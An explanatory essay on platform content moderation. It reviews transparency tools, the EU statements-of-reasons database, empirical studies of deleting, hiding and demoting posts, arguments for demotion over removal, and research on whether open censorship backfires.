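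LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) summarises a survey of 100 pole-dancing creators by the researcher Carolina Are. The group had reason to be suspicious of Instagram, which in 2019 apologised to pole dancers for hiding posts under their most-used hashtags and said it had done so in error. In the survey, 65% said notifications about alleged violations had not improved their experience of the app, and 72% said the same about being able to appeal.

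The creators complained that the tool showed which posts Instagram could not recommend but not what was wrong with them or how to avoid another penalty. Some won an appeal only for Instagram to flag the same post again, and others never learned the outcome of their appeals. Creators also had to look for the violations themselves. Many said they had started censoring their own posts. Are calls the tool "merely performative", a way for Meta to deflect accusations of secrecy.

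Her survey is good evidence of how the tool feels to people who run into it often, but weaker evidence about Instagram's users in general. Pole dancers post the kind of images the guidelines restrict, and someone with no violations has little reason to have an opinion. The survey also can't show how often Instagram's decisions were wrong. But the complaint about missing reasons doesn't depend on the sample, because any creator who knows only that a post is ineligible can't easily correct it or argue against the decision.

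X began testing something similar, a tool called Under the Hood, in August 2026, as Bell reported in *X is testing a tool that will let users see* (2026). In the announcement, which Social Media Today quotes, the company said it wanted users to be able to check for themselves whether their posts were being held back. The tool covers the internal labels that X's systems attach to posts and accounts. A writer for Roboin Blog (2026) had access by the end of August and found that it offered "aggregate stats" for the previous month. The writer also noticed that X had avoided the word "shadowban" in its announcement. In September, X added information about reductions made because of local laws, according to Washenko (2026) in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*.

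Authors can learn from monthly totals that some of their posts had labels, which is more than X's authors knew before, but they may not learn which posts were labelled or how the labels affected them. The tool can also report only what X's systems record as a label. X has told California's attorney general that it applies a restricted-reach label when it restricts content. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the August code, disputes that X's labels are complete, citing a routine for detecting coordinated spam in replies. One person's interpretation of one routine is weak evidence. But in any ranked feed, reach can fall without a label if the platform lowers a weight or the model learns to predict less engagement for a certain kind of post.

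### The EU's database of moderation decisions

EU law requires a platform that restricts a user's content to give a statement of reasons and to send a copy, without personal data, to the Transparency Database. Each entry records what the platform did and when, the type of violation, and whether software detected the violation or decided what to do about it. The visibility field has separate values for removal and demotion, so in principle anyone could count how often each platform removes or demotes posts.

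Decisions in the database are mostly about shopping. Google Shopping, which shows products from other companies' online stores, has filed far more statements than any social network. Merchants upload catalogues with huge numbers of offers and update them constantly, and software rejects offers for problems such as a wrong price or a forbidden product. Each rejected offer counts as one decision, just as a demoted political post does. The merchant's own web page stays up, so the rejection is formally a delisting. Most of the delistings in the totals therefore come from routine checks on product data, and anyone studying speech has to exclude them.

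*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight social platforms filed in the database for the second half of 2025 with the reports those platforms must publish for the same period. The table's two columns, which should match, give each source's count of the times a platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms.

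| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
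| X | none | 20.87 million |

Trujillo and colleagues don't divide these totals into removals and demotions, and the table shows why that split would be misleading for half the platforms. X has filed statements only about illegal content. It applies its "freedom of speech, not reach" restrictions to breaches of its own rules, so they should be counted in the 20.87 million actions in its report but not in the database. A researcher counting demotions in the database would find almost none from X, although it advertises them more than any other platform does. YouTube's report has about 176 times as many actions on user content as its database entries do.

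The entries that X does file are hard to believe. Nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements concern synthetic media, and X claims that people handled practically all of them without automation on the day the content appeared. The company filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and then caught up, with a median delay of 31 days. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries the lowest possible mark for quality but its published report one of the highest. They suspect that separate teams produce the two.

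Facebook's and Instagram's reports agree fairly well with the database on totals, but not on automation. The reports describe extensive automated moderation, yet neither platform marked any database entry as fully automated.

In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections for signs that platforms had changed their moderation. They found one clear case, a burst of decisions by LinkedIn about misleading election comments, which they could identify because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. Elsewhere, platforms often chose "scope of platform service", a catch-all that covers anything from age limits to nudity. On average, platforms used it for about 43% of statements in the database's first hundred days and 41% in the last hundred days of the study.

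Platforms left the optional fields almost entirely empty, and four of the eight never filled in any. In one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements saying it had moderated videos before they were posted, an error that a basic check would have caught. These were about 0.1% of that day's entries, too few to distort a total but enough to spoil a study of a small category. If platforms did demote more political posts before the elections, Shahi and colleagues might not have been able to detect it.

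### The size of the penalty and the reach lost

Two published figures come close to measuring how much reach a post loses when a platform limits it. Platformer reported that Meta had found internally that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. X said in 2023 that a post with a restricted-reach label got 81% less reach than a healthy post, according to esome, an agency that repeated the company's figures.

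X's 81% figure compares labelled posts with healthy ones, so it doesn't measure how much the restriction reduced a post's reach. X would get the same figure whenever healthy posts averaged 1,000 views and posts labelled as hateful averaged 190. But if the hateful posts would have averaged 2,000 views without the label, as Zuckerberg's theory of borderline content might suggest, the restriction reduced their reach by about 90%, compared with a little over half if they would have averaged 400. Meta could have made a better comparison by switching the demotion off for a random group of users, but the leaked finding came without an explanation of how the company reached it.

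Neither figure would help an individual author. Under Meta's rules, reductions vary with the author's record and the classifier's confidence, and Meta may temporarily adjust them in one region or during a critical event, but the rules don't specify their size. Account Status and Under the Hood report violations and labels. The EU's form has a field for a visibility restriction's end date but none for its strength. Someone with X's August code might be able to work out what fraction a penalty multiplies a score by, but the number of readers lost would still depend on the scores of competing posts, which only X has.

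## What removal and reduction do to readers and authors

Removal and reduction can limit harm by keeping bad posts away from readers or by leading authors to write fewer of them. To measure either effect, researchers need data on what people saw and what they posted afterwards, which usually only the platform has. Two teams got such data, one from Facebook and one from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

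### Deletion and hiding on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Meta. A Facebook classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. If a comment scored above a certain threshold, Facebook hid it, and readers could see it only by changing a setting to show all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned its author. If the author had recently broken the rules, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

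The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, which looks only at cases close to a threshold. Comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score above 0.90 (an invented figure). Comments at 0.899 and 0.901 are almost equally bad, and the people who wrote them are probably similar too, but Facebook deletes only the one at 0.901. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold go on to break the rules less often than people whose comments scored just below it, deletion is probably the reason.

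The real threshold wasn't strict. Facebook sometimes deleted comments below it, for instance after a user reported them, and other systems exempted some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in how often Facebook deleted comments there:

effect of deletion = change in later violations ÷ change in the probability of deletion

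If the probability of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and average later violations fall from 0.30 to 0.24 (again invented numbers), the effect is −0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations for each deleted comment.

In the table, a violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and a short thread is one with 20 or fewer comments before Facebook stepped in.

| What the researchers counted | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deletion | Effect of hiding |
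|---|---|---|---|
| Later violations in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| A first offender's violations in the next week | 0.23 | −0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| A first offender's comments in the next week | 13 | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

Deletion roughly halved first offenders' violations in the first week. These users also commented less at first. After four weeks that decline was small and no longer significant, but their violations were still down, so they seem to have come back and behaved better. Repeat offenders' violations fell by similar amounts over most of the periods studied. The study found no significant effect of deletion in longer threads, but those estimates are too uncertain to rule one out.

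Hiding had no significant effect on any outcome. For first offenders, the largest drop within the 95% confidence interval was 0.011 violations in the first week, about a tenth of the effect of deletion.

The two effects have different baselines, though. Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study measures what deletion and a warning add to hiding. It measures the effect of hiding against leaving a comment alone, but only for milder comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hiding might do more at a higher threshold. The study also counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so an author who learned to word threats in a way the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

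### Filtering on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In both, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half the participants and showed the other half everything. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers took no pay from the company and kept control of the analysis.

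In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. This was often too late to stop many people from reading the comment, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. Participants could switch the filter off for any thread, but did so less than 1% of the time they had the option.

In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor hid posts and comments without waiting for reports. It used Google's Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, to score them almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid any that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Judging by the averages in the full results, views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

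Neither trial found a reliable change in how often people visited, how much they viewed or how much they posted, and people didn't write fewer offensive posts or comments. The abstract reports no significant effect on any of the second trial's thirteen other measures, but the full results contain one exception. The average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% in the filtered group and 2.6% in the other group (p = 0.005). Hiding the most toxic comments would be expected to produce a similar drop, so the result mostly reflects the filter rather than a change in people's behaviour. It would also narrowly fail a strict correction for testing thirteen measures, which would require p below about 0.004.

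Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation for the first trial's null results. But a 95% cut can still be a small change in what people see. In the second trial's unfiltered group, only about one in 1,700 posts viewed and about one in 400 comments were offensive. People who stop seeing such rare content may not notice any difference. On a platform where one in ten posts is abusive, the same filter might well affect how often people visit.

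The trials were also less able to detect changes in offensive posting than their size suggests. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Because few people write offensive comments and a handful write many, an effect of that size in the second trial would be about half the average number per person. That trial could easily have missed the effect of a filter that cut offensive commenting by a third.

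A separate Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" on the measures of behaviour, but it adds little evidence. The researchers ran it on random samples of 1,000 participants, and in the second trial it also favoured "no effect" on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had plainly reduced those views.

The results are still good news for companies that worry about losing users by hiding offensive posts. Similarly, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to change what thousands of people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports less polarization without a loss of engagement. Its algorithms could add and remove posts as well as reorder them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of downranking.

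A much blunter change to the feed did reduce use. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalized feeds of two million users of a TikTok-like app in India with random posts. Over a month, they saw 27% fewer toxic posts (here, hateful posts about minorities) but spent 35% less time on the app. A random feed removes much of what people like, not just toxic posts, so the fall in use is weak evidence about the effects of downranking.

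The Indian users shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total, but were 18% more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. The effect came from people who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment. They went looking for posts that the algorithm no longer showed them, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Cutting exposure may therefore cut sharing by a much smaller percentage, at least among people who want toxic posts.

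### Would authors learn if someone told them?

Zuckerberg wanted demotion to discourage people from writing provocative posts, but hiding comments on Facebook apparently didn't have that effect. Grüning and Katsaros think the most straightforward explanation is that Facebook warns authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. This seems plausible, since authors can't easily learn from a penalty they don't know about.

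But neither study tests this explanation. Unlike Facebook's hidden comments, its deleted ones were visible to nobody, and their authors received a warning. The difference in later behaviour could come from the warning, the complete loss of an audience, or both.

The Nextdoor trials also can't show whether authors change after losing readers, with or without a message, because they randomized readers. Whether Nextdoor hid a post depended on who was reading, not on who wrote it, so an offensive author in the filtered group lost no more readers than one in the other group. The trials can show whether people write fewer offensive posts when they see fewer of them.

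One Facebook result complicates the explanation. When Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread also committed about 0.88 fewer violations, although Facebook didn't notify them. Perhaps the warned author left the argument and gave the others less to react to, in which case the warning still mattered. Or perhaps the deleted comment would have provoked people who had chosen to see hidden comments.

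A platform could test the explanation by randomly assigning the authors of borderline comments to three groups:

1. The platform hides the comment and tells the author nothing.
2. The platform hides the comment and tells the author why.
3. The platform deletes the comment and tells the author why.

If the notice itself changes behaviour, authors who learn that their comment was hidden should improve about as much as authors who learn that it was deleted. If they do no better than authors who are told nothing, deletion itself matters. The platform would need a large sample of people who had already written borderline comments, because violations are rare. It would also have to choose the uninformed authors from outside the EU, because EU law requires large platforms to tell people about demotions.

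How users are told about a removal may also affect how they respond. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed Reddit users after 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Researchers could not have seen most of these events on other platforms. The study sorted users' responses into self-censorship (posting much less), resistance (continuing to break the rules) and compliance (neither). Users complied most, and censored themselves least, when a bot told them about the removal. They censored themselves most when the message came from the moderation team's shared account. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance to routine removals, but they could backfire when the violation was serious.

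This isn't enough to show that platforms should have bots send all their messages. The senders weren't assigned at random, and bots may handle more of the simple mistakes that users readily correct, such as a missing tag in a title. Every user in the study had also received a message, so it can't show what they would have done without one. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which summarises earlier research, likewise concludes that no measure works equally well for every user and outcome.

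Notice can also help spammers, which is why Pryor's invisible posts depended on secrecy. Whether telling authors is useful or harmful depends on whether they will use the information to comply or to evade. The fall in first offenders' violations on Facebook suggests that many ordinary users would comply, but we can't assume the same of someone who posts one advertisement from fifty accounts.

### The case for demoting instead of deleting

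Reduction can protect readers even if no author learns anything from it. Nextdoor hid nearly all offensive posts from people's feeds without deleting anything. Reduction is useful when a post is unpleasant but breaks no rule, or when a classifier's confidence is too low to justify deletion. A wrongly demoted post may still reach some people, and the author's followers can often find it.

The political philosopher Jeff Howard and his colleague Beatriz Kira argue in a 2026 paper in the journal *Law and Philosophy* that platforms should often demote harmful content where they would now remove it. Howard explained the argument in UCL Uncovering Politics' *Remove or Reduce?*, a podcast episode. He and Kira start from international human-rights law, partly because platforms and Meta's Oversight Board already appeal to it, and apply five tests to any restriction on speech:

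1. **Legitimacy:** the restriction serves a recognised goal, such as protecting people from violence.
2. **Legality:** the platform announces the rule clearly in advance and applies it evenly.
3. **Suitability:** the restriction can achieve the goal.
4. **Necessity:** nothing milder would achieve it.
5. **Proportionality:** the benefits are enough to justify the costs.

Human-rights law traditionally binds states, and a company that demotes a post can't arrest anyone. Howard replies that the largest platforms have so much influence on public debate that they still need to justify what they suppress, especially if they present themselves as places for free speech. He accepts that the tests may give different results for companies. A platform might be justified in demoting some false claims that a government would not be justified in banning, because governments could abuse that power before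 an election.

Howard thinks removing posts that deny humans are causing climate change fails the necessity test if the goal is to keep public debate about the climate rational, because it is enough to stop such posts from dominating the debate. Demotion does that and still lets people express the view. He wouldn't allow a platform to demote one side of a reasonable disagreement, but he thinks it can demote a claim that does harm and that nearly all qualified experts agree is false.

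The argument is strongest for harm that builds up. One video about intermittent fasting or one racially insensitive joke probably does little damage, but a constant stream of them can do a lot. Removing each post would be a harsh response to a small wrong, particularly since removal often adds a strike to the author's account, and several strikes can lead to suspension. Demotion could reduce how many of these posts people see without punishing anyone so severely. Howard (2024) had already argued in *The Ethics of Social Media* that platforms have a duty not to amplify innocent posts that become harmful only through amplification.

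Legal bodies may find this kind of harm hard to assess. According to Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law*, human-rights bodies usually look at the facts of single cases, but often no single person is directly responsible for cumulative harm.

In practice, a fixed penalty may still leave a post in the feeds of the people keenest to see it. For fasting videos, these may include the vulnerable teenagers Howard most wants to protect, who could keep seeing a steady stream of them even as average views fell sharply. Limiting how many such videos the platform shows any one person would fit Howard's argument better than penalizing each video. Howard admits that the framework depends on empirical guesses about the effects of different kinds of speech.

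Whether a measure passes the suitability test also depends on its goal. Howard says demotion passes almost by definition when the goal is to reduce visibility, and the Nextdoor trials support this claim. If the goal is to make authors behave better, the Facebook results give little reason to think that hiding comments without notice would pass.

Howard and Kira's argument doesn't justify secret demotion, because the legality test requires a platform to publish its rules. Macdonald and Vaughan, in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, similarly argue that a platform needs clear definitions to give users fair warning of what it may moderate. Some companies have told Howard that a published policy is all they owe to authors. He leans towards requiring more, and thinks people should at least be able to check in their settings whether the platform has demoted a particular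 post. He wouldn't extend this to posts that the system ranks low because it predicts readers will find them boring, since no one has judged those posts harmful.

Emily McTernan, the podcast's host, raised the objection that demotion is either too weak to work or so strong that it amounts to a ban. She imagined a totalitarian state that allows a book to be published but prints only a handful of copies and keeps them in a bunker. Howard conceded that demotion varies in degree and that severe demotion comes close to removal. The researcher Monica Horten goes further in Iptegrity's *Algorithms Patrolling Content*, a study of shadow bans on Facebook pages. She concluded that shadow bans significantly interfere with freedom of expression and are not a soft option.

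Whether demotion is milder than removal therefore depends on how much reach it takes away and from whom. A demotion that takes away a fifth of a post's readers is clearly milder than deletion, but one that takes away 99% may not be milder in any way the author would care about. Platforms rarely publish how much they reduce a post's reach, so outsiders usually can't apply Howard and Kira's proportionality test to a particular demotion.

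## When suppression draws attention to what it suppresses

Michael Pryor hid trolls' posts because he expected an open ban to provoke them. Many people believe a broader version of his idea, that people will want to see whatever a censor openly tries to suppress. If that's true, telling people about removals and reductions in reach draws attention to the posts, which gives platforms a strong motive to keep quiet. Most of the evidence concerns governments, libraries and web companies rather than ranked feeds, because outsiders can count what people do after a website becomes unavailable or a school withdraws a book.

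### Streisand's photograph

In February 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million over a picture of her Malibu house, one of thousands in his online archive of the California coastline. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the picture had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after news of the lawsuit spread, people downloaded it more than 420,000 times. A court dismissed the case that December. In 2005 the blogger Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" for an attempt to suppress information that brings it more attention.

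The observation is much older than the name. Jansen and Martin cite the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that while it was dangerous to own the works Nero had banned, people read them eagerly, but forgot them once they were easy to get.

*Exploring the Streisand effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three possible explanations for such cases: people find censorship interesting in itself, they take it as a sign that the information is worth knowing, and it offends them. Hobbs and Roberts (2017) suggest a fourth, habit, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, a study of China's block on Instagram. The first three require people to notice the censorship, while habit only requires them to notice that they can't reach something they regularly use.

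| Mechanism | What people have to notice | What they then do |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Someone is suppressing a particular thing | Look at it |
| Signal | The person with something to lose chose to act | Search harder, expecting to find something |
| Outrage | Someone is suppressing it unfairly | Protest, copy it, pass it on |
| Habit | Something they use has stopped working | Find another way to get it |

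Unlike the other mechanisms, habit doesn't require anyone to know about the censorship. People whose favourite app stops working may look for a fix even if they blame their phone.

*The Streisand effect* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) models the signal mechanism as a game. A star knows whether a photo is embarrassing or neutral and decides whether to censor it. The public sees what the star does, guesses how embarrassing the photo is, and searches accordingly. Censorship makes the photo harder to find but gives people a reason to look.

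Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people would look for a photo they believed was neutral, and that all of them would find it. If censorship makes 40% of people look and a quarter of those succeed, 10% see the photo, five times as many as before. But if 60% would have looked anyway, censorship shrinks the audience to 25% at most, even if everyone looks. Suppression can therefore increase the audience for obscure material much more than for famous material.

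Hagenbach and Koessler show that if everyone is fully rational, nobody censors a photo that the public would probably not have found while believing it was neutral. In their model, the Streisand effect occurs only when the person censoring the photo misjudges what censoring it reveals. An experienced censor should make that mistake less often than a first-time censor. The public also has to see the censorship, so a censor who can hide it sends no signal.

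### Five ways to limit outrage

Jansen and Martin concentrate on outrage. They treat the Streisand effect as what happens when a censor fails to contain public anger, and they list five tactics for containing it:

1. Hide the existence of the censorship.
2. Devalue its target, so that people care less about the loss.
3. Reinterpret events by lying, playing down the consequences, blaming others or choosing a benign description.
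4. Use official channels, such as courts or complaints procedures, to give an appearance of justice.
5. Intimidate opponents, or reward them for keeping quiet.

If the first tactic succeeds, a censor may not need the other four. Soviet censors cut passages from the supposedly complete works of Lenin and concealed the cuts. The cuts stayed secret until the archives opened after 1991, when revealing them helped the new government rather than embarrassing the old one.

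Hiding something can also draw attention to it. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped newspapers from reporting a question in the British parliament about toxic waste, and even from mentioning the order. The Guardian then told readers that it couldn't report a parliamentary question. Twitter users worked out overnight which question it was. Trafigura gave up by midday, but the order had already put a three-year-old story about waste back in the news, now as a story about press freedom.

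The list describes how a censor could reduce anger, but we can't use it to tell an honest explanation from a dishonest one. When platforms moderate content, they blame software faults and offer appeals, which both match tactics on the list. Yet some of the faults may be real, and some appeals procedures are fair.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Most censorship in China provokes very little open resistance. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) divided the government's methods into three groups. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government mostly reserves for journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information more expensive or tiresome to get, as the Great Firewall does by blocking foreign websites. Flooding buries information under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government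 workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year.

Reducing a post's reach is a kind of friction, because people can still find the post if they know to look for it.

Friction is easier to miss than a threat of punishment, which works only if people know about it. In a survey of Chinese city dwellers, only half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed. In other surveys, few people reported losing a post, and readers rarely notice when somebody else's post disappears. Those who run into a block may mistake it for a computer problem.

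Roberts later argued in *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) that to be resilient to censorship, people need to be aware of it, have an incentive to seek the information, and have the resources to get around the censorship. Authoritarian governments, in her account, have adapted by reducing both awareness of censorship and demand for the information.

The Chinese surveys suggest that knowing about the firewall isn't enough to make most people bypass it. About half of urban residents knew about it, but only about 3–5% reported using a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round the firewall by routing a connection through another country. When researchers asked people who knew about the firewall why they didn't bypass it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid.

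### China's block on Instagram

On 29 September 2014, a few days into large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts collected about 419,000 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China during September and October. Anyone who posted from there after the block had to be evading it. In the sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted before the block and 3,376 after it, or 53% as many.

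To estimate how many people this represented, Hobbs and Roberts multiplied by 4 because they had sampled areas with a quarter of China's population, by 30 because roughly one user in 30 posts on a given day, and by 40 because perhaps one post in 40 carries a location:

3,376 × 4 × 30 × 40 ≈ 16 million people

The answer is very sensitive to the last two factors. It falls to 8 million if one post in 20 carries a location. Some of these people already had a VPN, but many evidently got one that day. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China.

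The new VPN users could open everything else the firewall blocked. Twitter sign-ups from mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts argue that long-standing VPN users would have read those pages years earlier.

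Habit seems to explain this better than political backlash does. The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up. Almost 80% of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed were about arts, entertainment or sport. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for existing users. Twitter use had not risen noticeably during the first days of the protests, and it didn't rise in Hong Kong. A day or so after they arrived, the newcomers began to discuss the protests about as often as other users, so their political interest came after they had evaded the block.

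Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the Streisand effect. The block drew no new interest to Instagram, which lost about half its active users. Instead, people gained access to other things that the government had banned long before.

They expect a gateway effect when censorship is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they lost, and when evasion carries little risk of punishment. They contrast this with Google, which China slowed down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, perhaps so that people would gradually stop using it. In *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an article from APARC, a Stanford research centre, Roberts calls sudden, visible censorship an "Achilles heel" of friction.

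Suppression in a ranked feed is more like the slow throttling of Google than the block on Instagram. If an author's posts gradually disappear from a reader's feed, other posts take their place, so the reader can keep using the feed as usual and may never notice that anything is missing.

### Open bans that reduced attention

The title of *Censorship is Futile* (2014), a study of internet censorship in Pakistan and Turkey, makes the strongest version of the claim that censorship backfires, but the paper warns that the Streisand effect is not a complete remedy for censorship. Later studies have mostly found that open bans reduce attention, sometimes after a brief surge.

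Ukraine suddenly and publicly banned the Russian-owned social network VKontakte in 2017. The vast majority of users could bypass the ban legally and technically, but Golovchenko found in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* that activity on the network still fell. This is consistent with the Chinese data. Instagram also lost a large share of its users when China blocked it, so a ban can keep millions of people off a service even if millions of others evade it.

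Efforts to suppress Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, briefly drew attention to it before its activity declined. On 3 September 2022, after a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting the site against attacks that flood it with traffic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, found that worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits doubled, but only for a few days. Other companies also withdrew their services, and the forum went down completely for about a week in September and another in October. By the end of the year, its posts, active users and traffic had fallen by about half.

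Most of those who left were casual users, about 87% of whom stopped using the forum. Half the core members stayed, moving to Telegram or to other web addresses during the outages. The forum also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first weeks. So the forum's operator and its most committed members resisted the action with determination, while the wider public lost interest. The campaigners also lost interest and stopped tweeting about the forum within weeks.

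One forum can't establish a general pattern, but *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers by large platforms. The study measured attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which a ban from Twitter or YouTube doesn't directly affect, and used influencers whom the platforms banned later as a comparison group. Twelve months after a ban, searches were 63% lower than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and page views were 43% lower (24% to 57%). Page views rose at first and then fell below their earlier level.

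The researchers found these bans through news that Reddit users had shared, so people had noticed all of them. If publicity usually made bans backfire, the effect should have shown up here. But platforms may ban people near the height of their fame, when attention is due to fall anyway. Using influencers banned later as a comparison partly addresses this, provided attention to both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Searches also don't measure how committed the remaining followers are. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that some people became more active and more toxic after moving to fringe platforms.

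The European Union publicly banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from 2 March 2022. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025) used a language model to classify 677,780 tweets about the war and compared users inside and outside the EU. The ban cut pro-Russian tweets per active user day by 10.9%, with the largest effect on people who had been directly connected to the outlets. Other active suppliers of pro-Russian content didn't post more to compensate. Caesmann and colleagues think these suppliers had relied on RT and Sputnik for topics, because their tweets overlapped less with the outlets' themes after the ban.

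YouTube's ban on Russian state media had a more mixed result. Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found that the ban nearly ended comments on the banned outlets' videos, but comments on videos outside the ban suddenly increased. Attention may therefore move to similar content even when the suppressed content loses nearly all of it.

### The cases nobody hears about

Famous examples make suppression seem to fail more often than it does. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 attempts to suppress something, 20 backfire and 980 work. If the public hears about all 20 failures and 5 of the successes, 80% of the known cases are failures, although the true failure rate is 2%. Jansen and Martin acknowledge that studying only instances of the Streisand effect leaves "no control group", and that the most successful censorship may be entirely unknown. They add that schools and workplaces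 routinely ban things without backfire.

They partly address this by studying what they call layered censorship, where a few people know a lot and most know nothing. One example is Echelon, a secret spying system run by the United States and four allies. British activists uncovered parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1996 book by the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager described it in detail to a small audience. Most people knew nothing of such programmes until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Awareness among specialists evidently wasn't enough to produce wide resistance.

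The studies of influencers avoid part of the selection problem because they start from a list of bans and then look at the outcomes. But a ban got on the list only if somebody noticed it, and none of this research covers demotions that no one detected.

People also don't notice suppression at random. In 2012 a Scottish council stopped nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog, then reversed the ban after national news coverage. The blog had already received three million hits in two months. People probably noticed the ban because they already cared about the blog, and they might have objected for the same reason. Comparing famous bans with obscure ones therefore mixes the effect of noticing a ban with the effect of already caring about what was banned.

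### Studies in which awareness varies

To isolate the effect of awareness, a study would have to hold the suppression constant and change only who knows about it. Book bans in the United States come fairly close to meeting that condition. For *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) obtained lending records from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries banned 468 of the titles in their data. They compared changes in borrowing of these books with changes for similar books that were not banned.

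Borrowing of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by 12%, while borrowing of the other titles did not change significantly. The 25 had more coverage in the news and on Twitter than the rest, and users of the book site Goodreads were much more likely to file them under headings such as "banned books". Within the 25, the estimates imply a rise of about 25% for titles with high visibility on Twitter and essentially none for the others. Books by less experienced authors accounted for the whole gain, as the signal model would predict if bans mainly help material that few people knew about.

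This is the best evidence in the literature that publicity matters, but it has weaknesses. The measure of visibility includes tweets from the months after the bans, so a book that was becoming popular for other reasons could have had both more tweets and more loans. More importantly, a ban in one school district left the book on sale and in other libraries. Borrowing rose by about 11% in states with no bans. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can't observe what happened in the libraries that withdrew the books, and they warn that a national ban might work differently. When a platform removes a post, curious readers may have nowhere else to find it.

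Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the EU and told a randomly chosen half about the ban on RT and Sputnik. Those who were told rated the EU lower on upholding free speech and independent media, by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 11.3% of the earlier level of approval. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The drop came mainly from people who placed themselves in the political centre.

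Random assignment makes this a cleaner test of awareness than the book study, though some participants already knew about the ban and were only reminded of it. The outcome was an opinion given in a survey, which didn't require anyone to complain, evade the ban or otherwise act on it.

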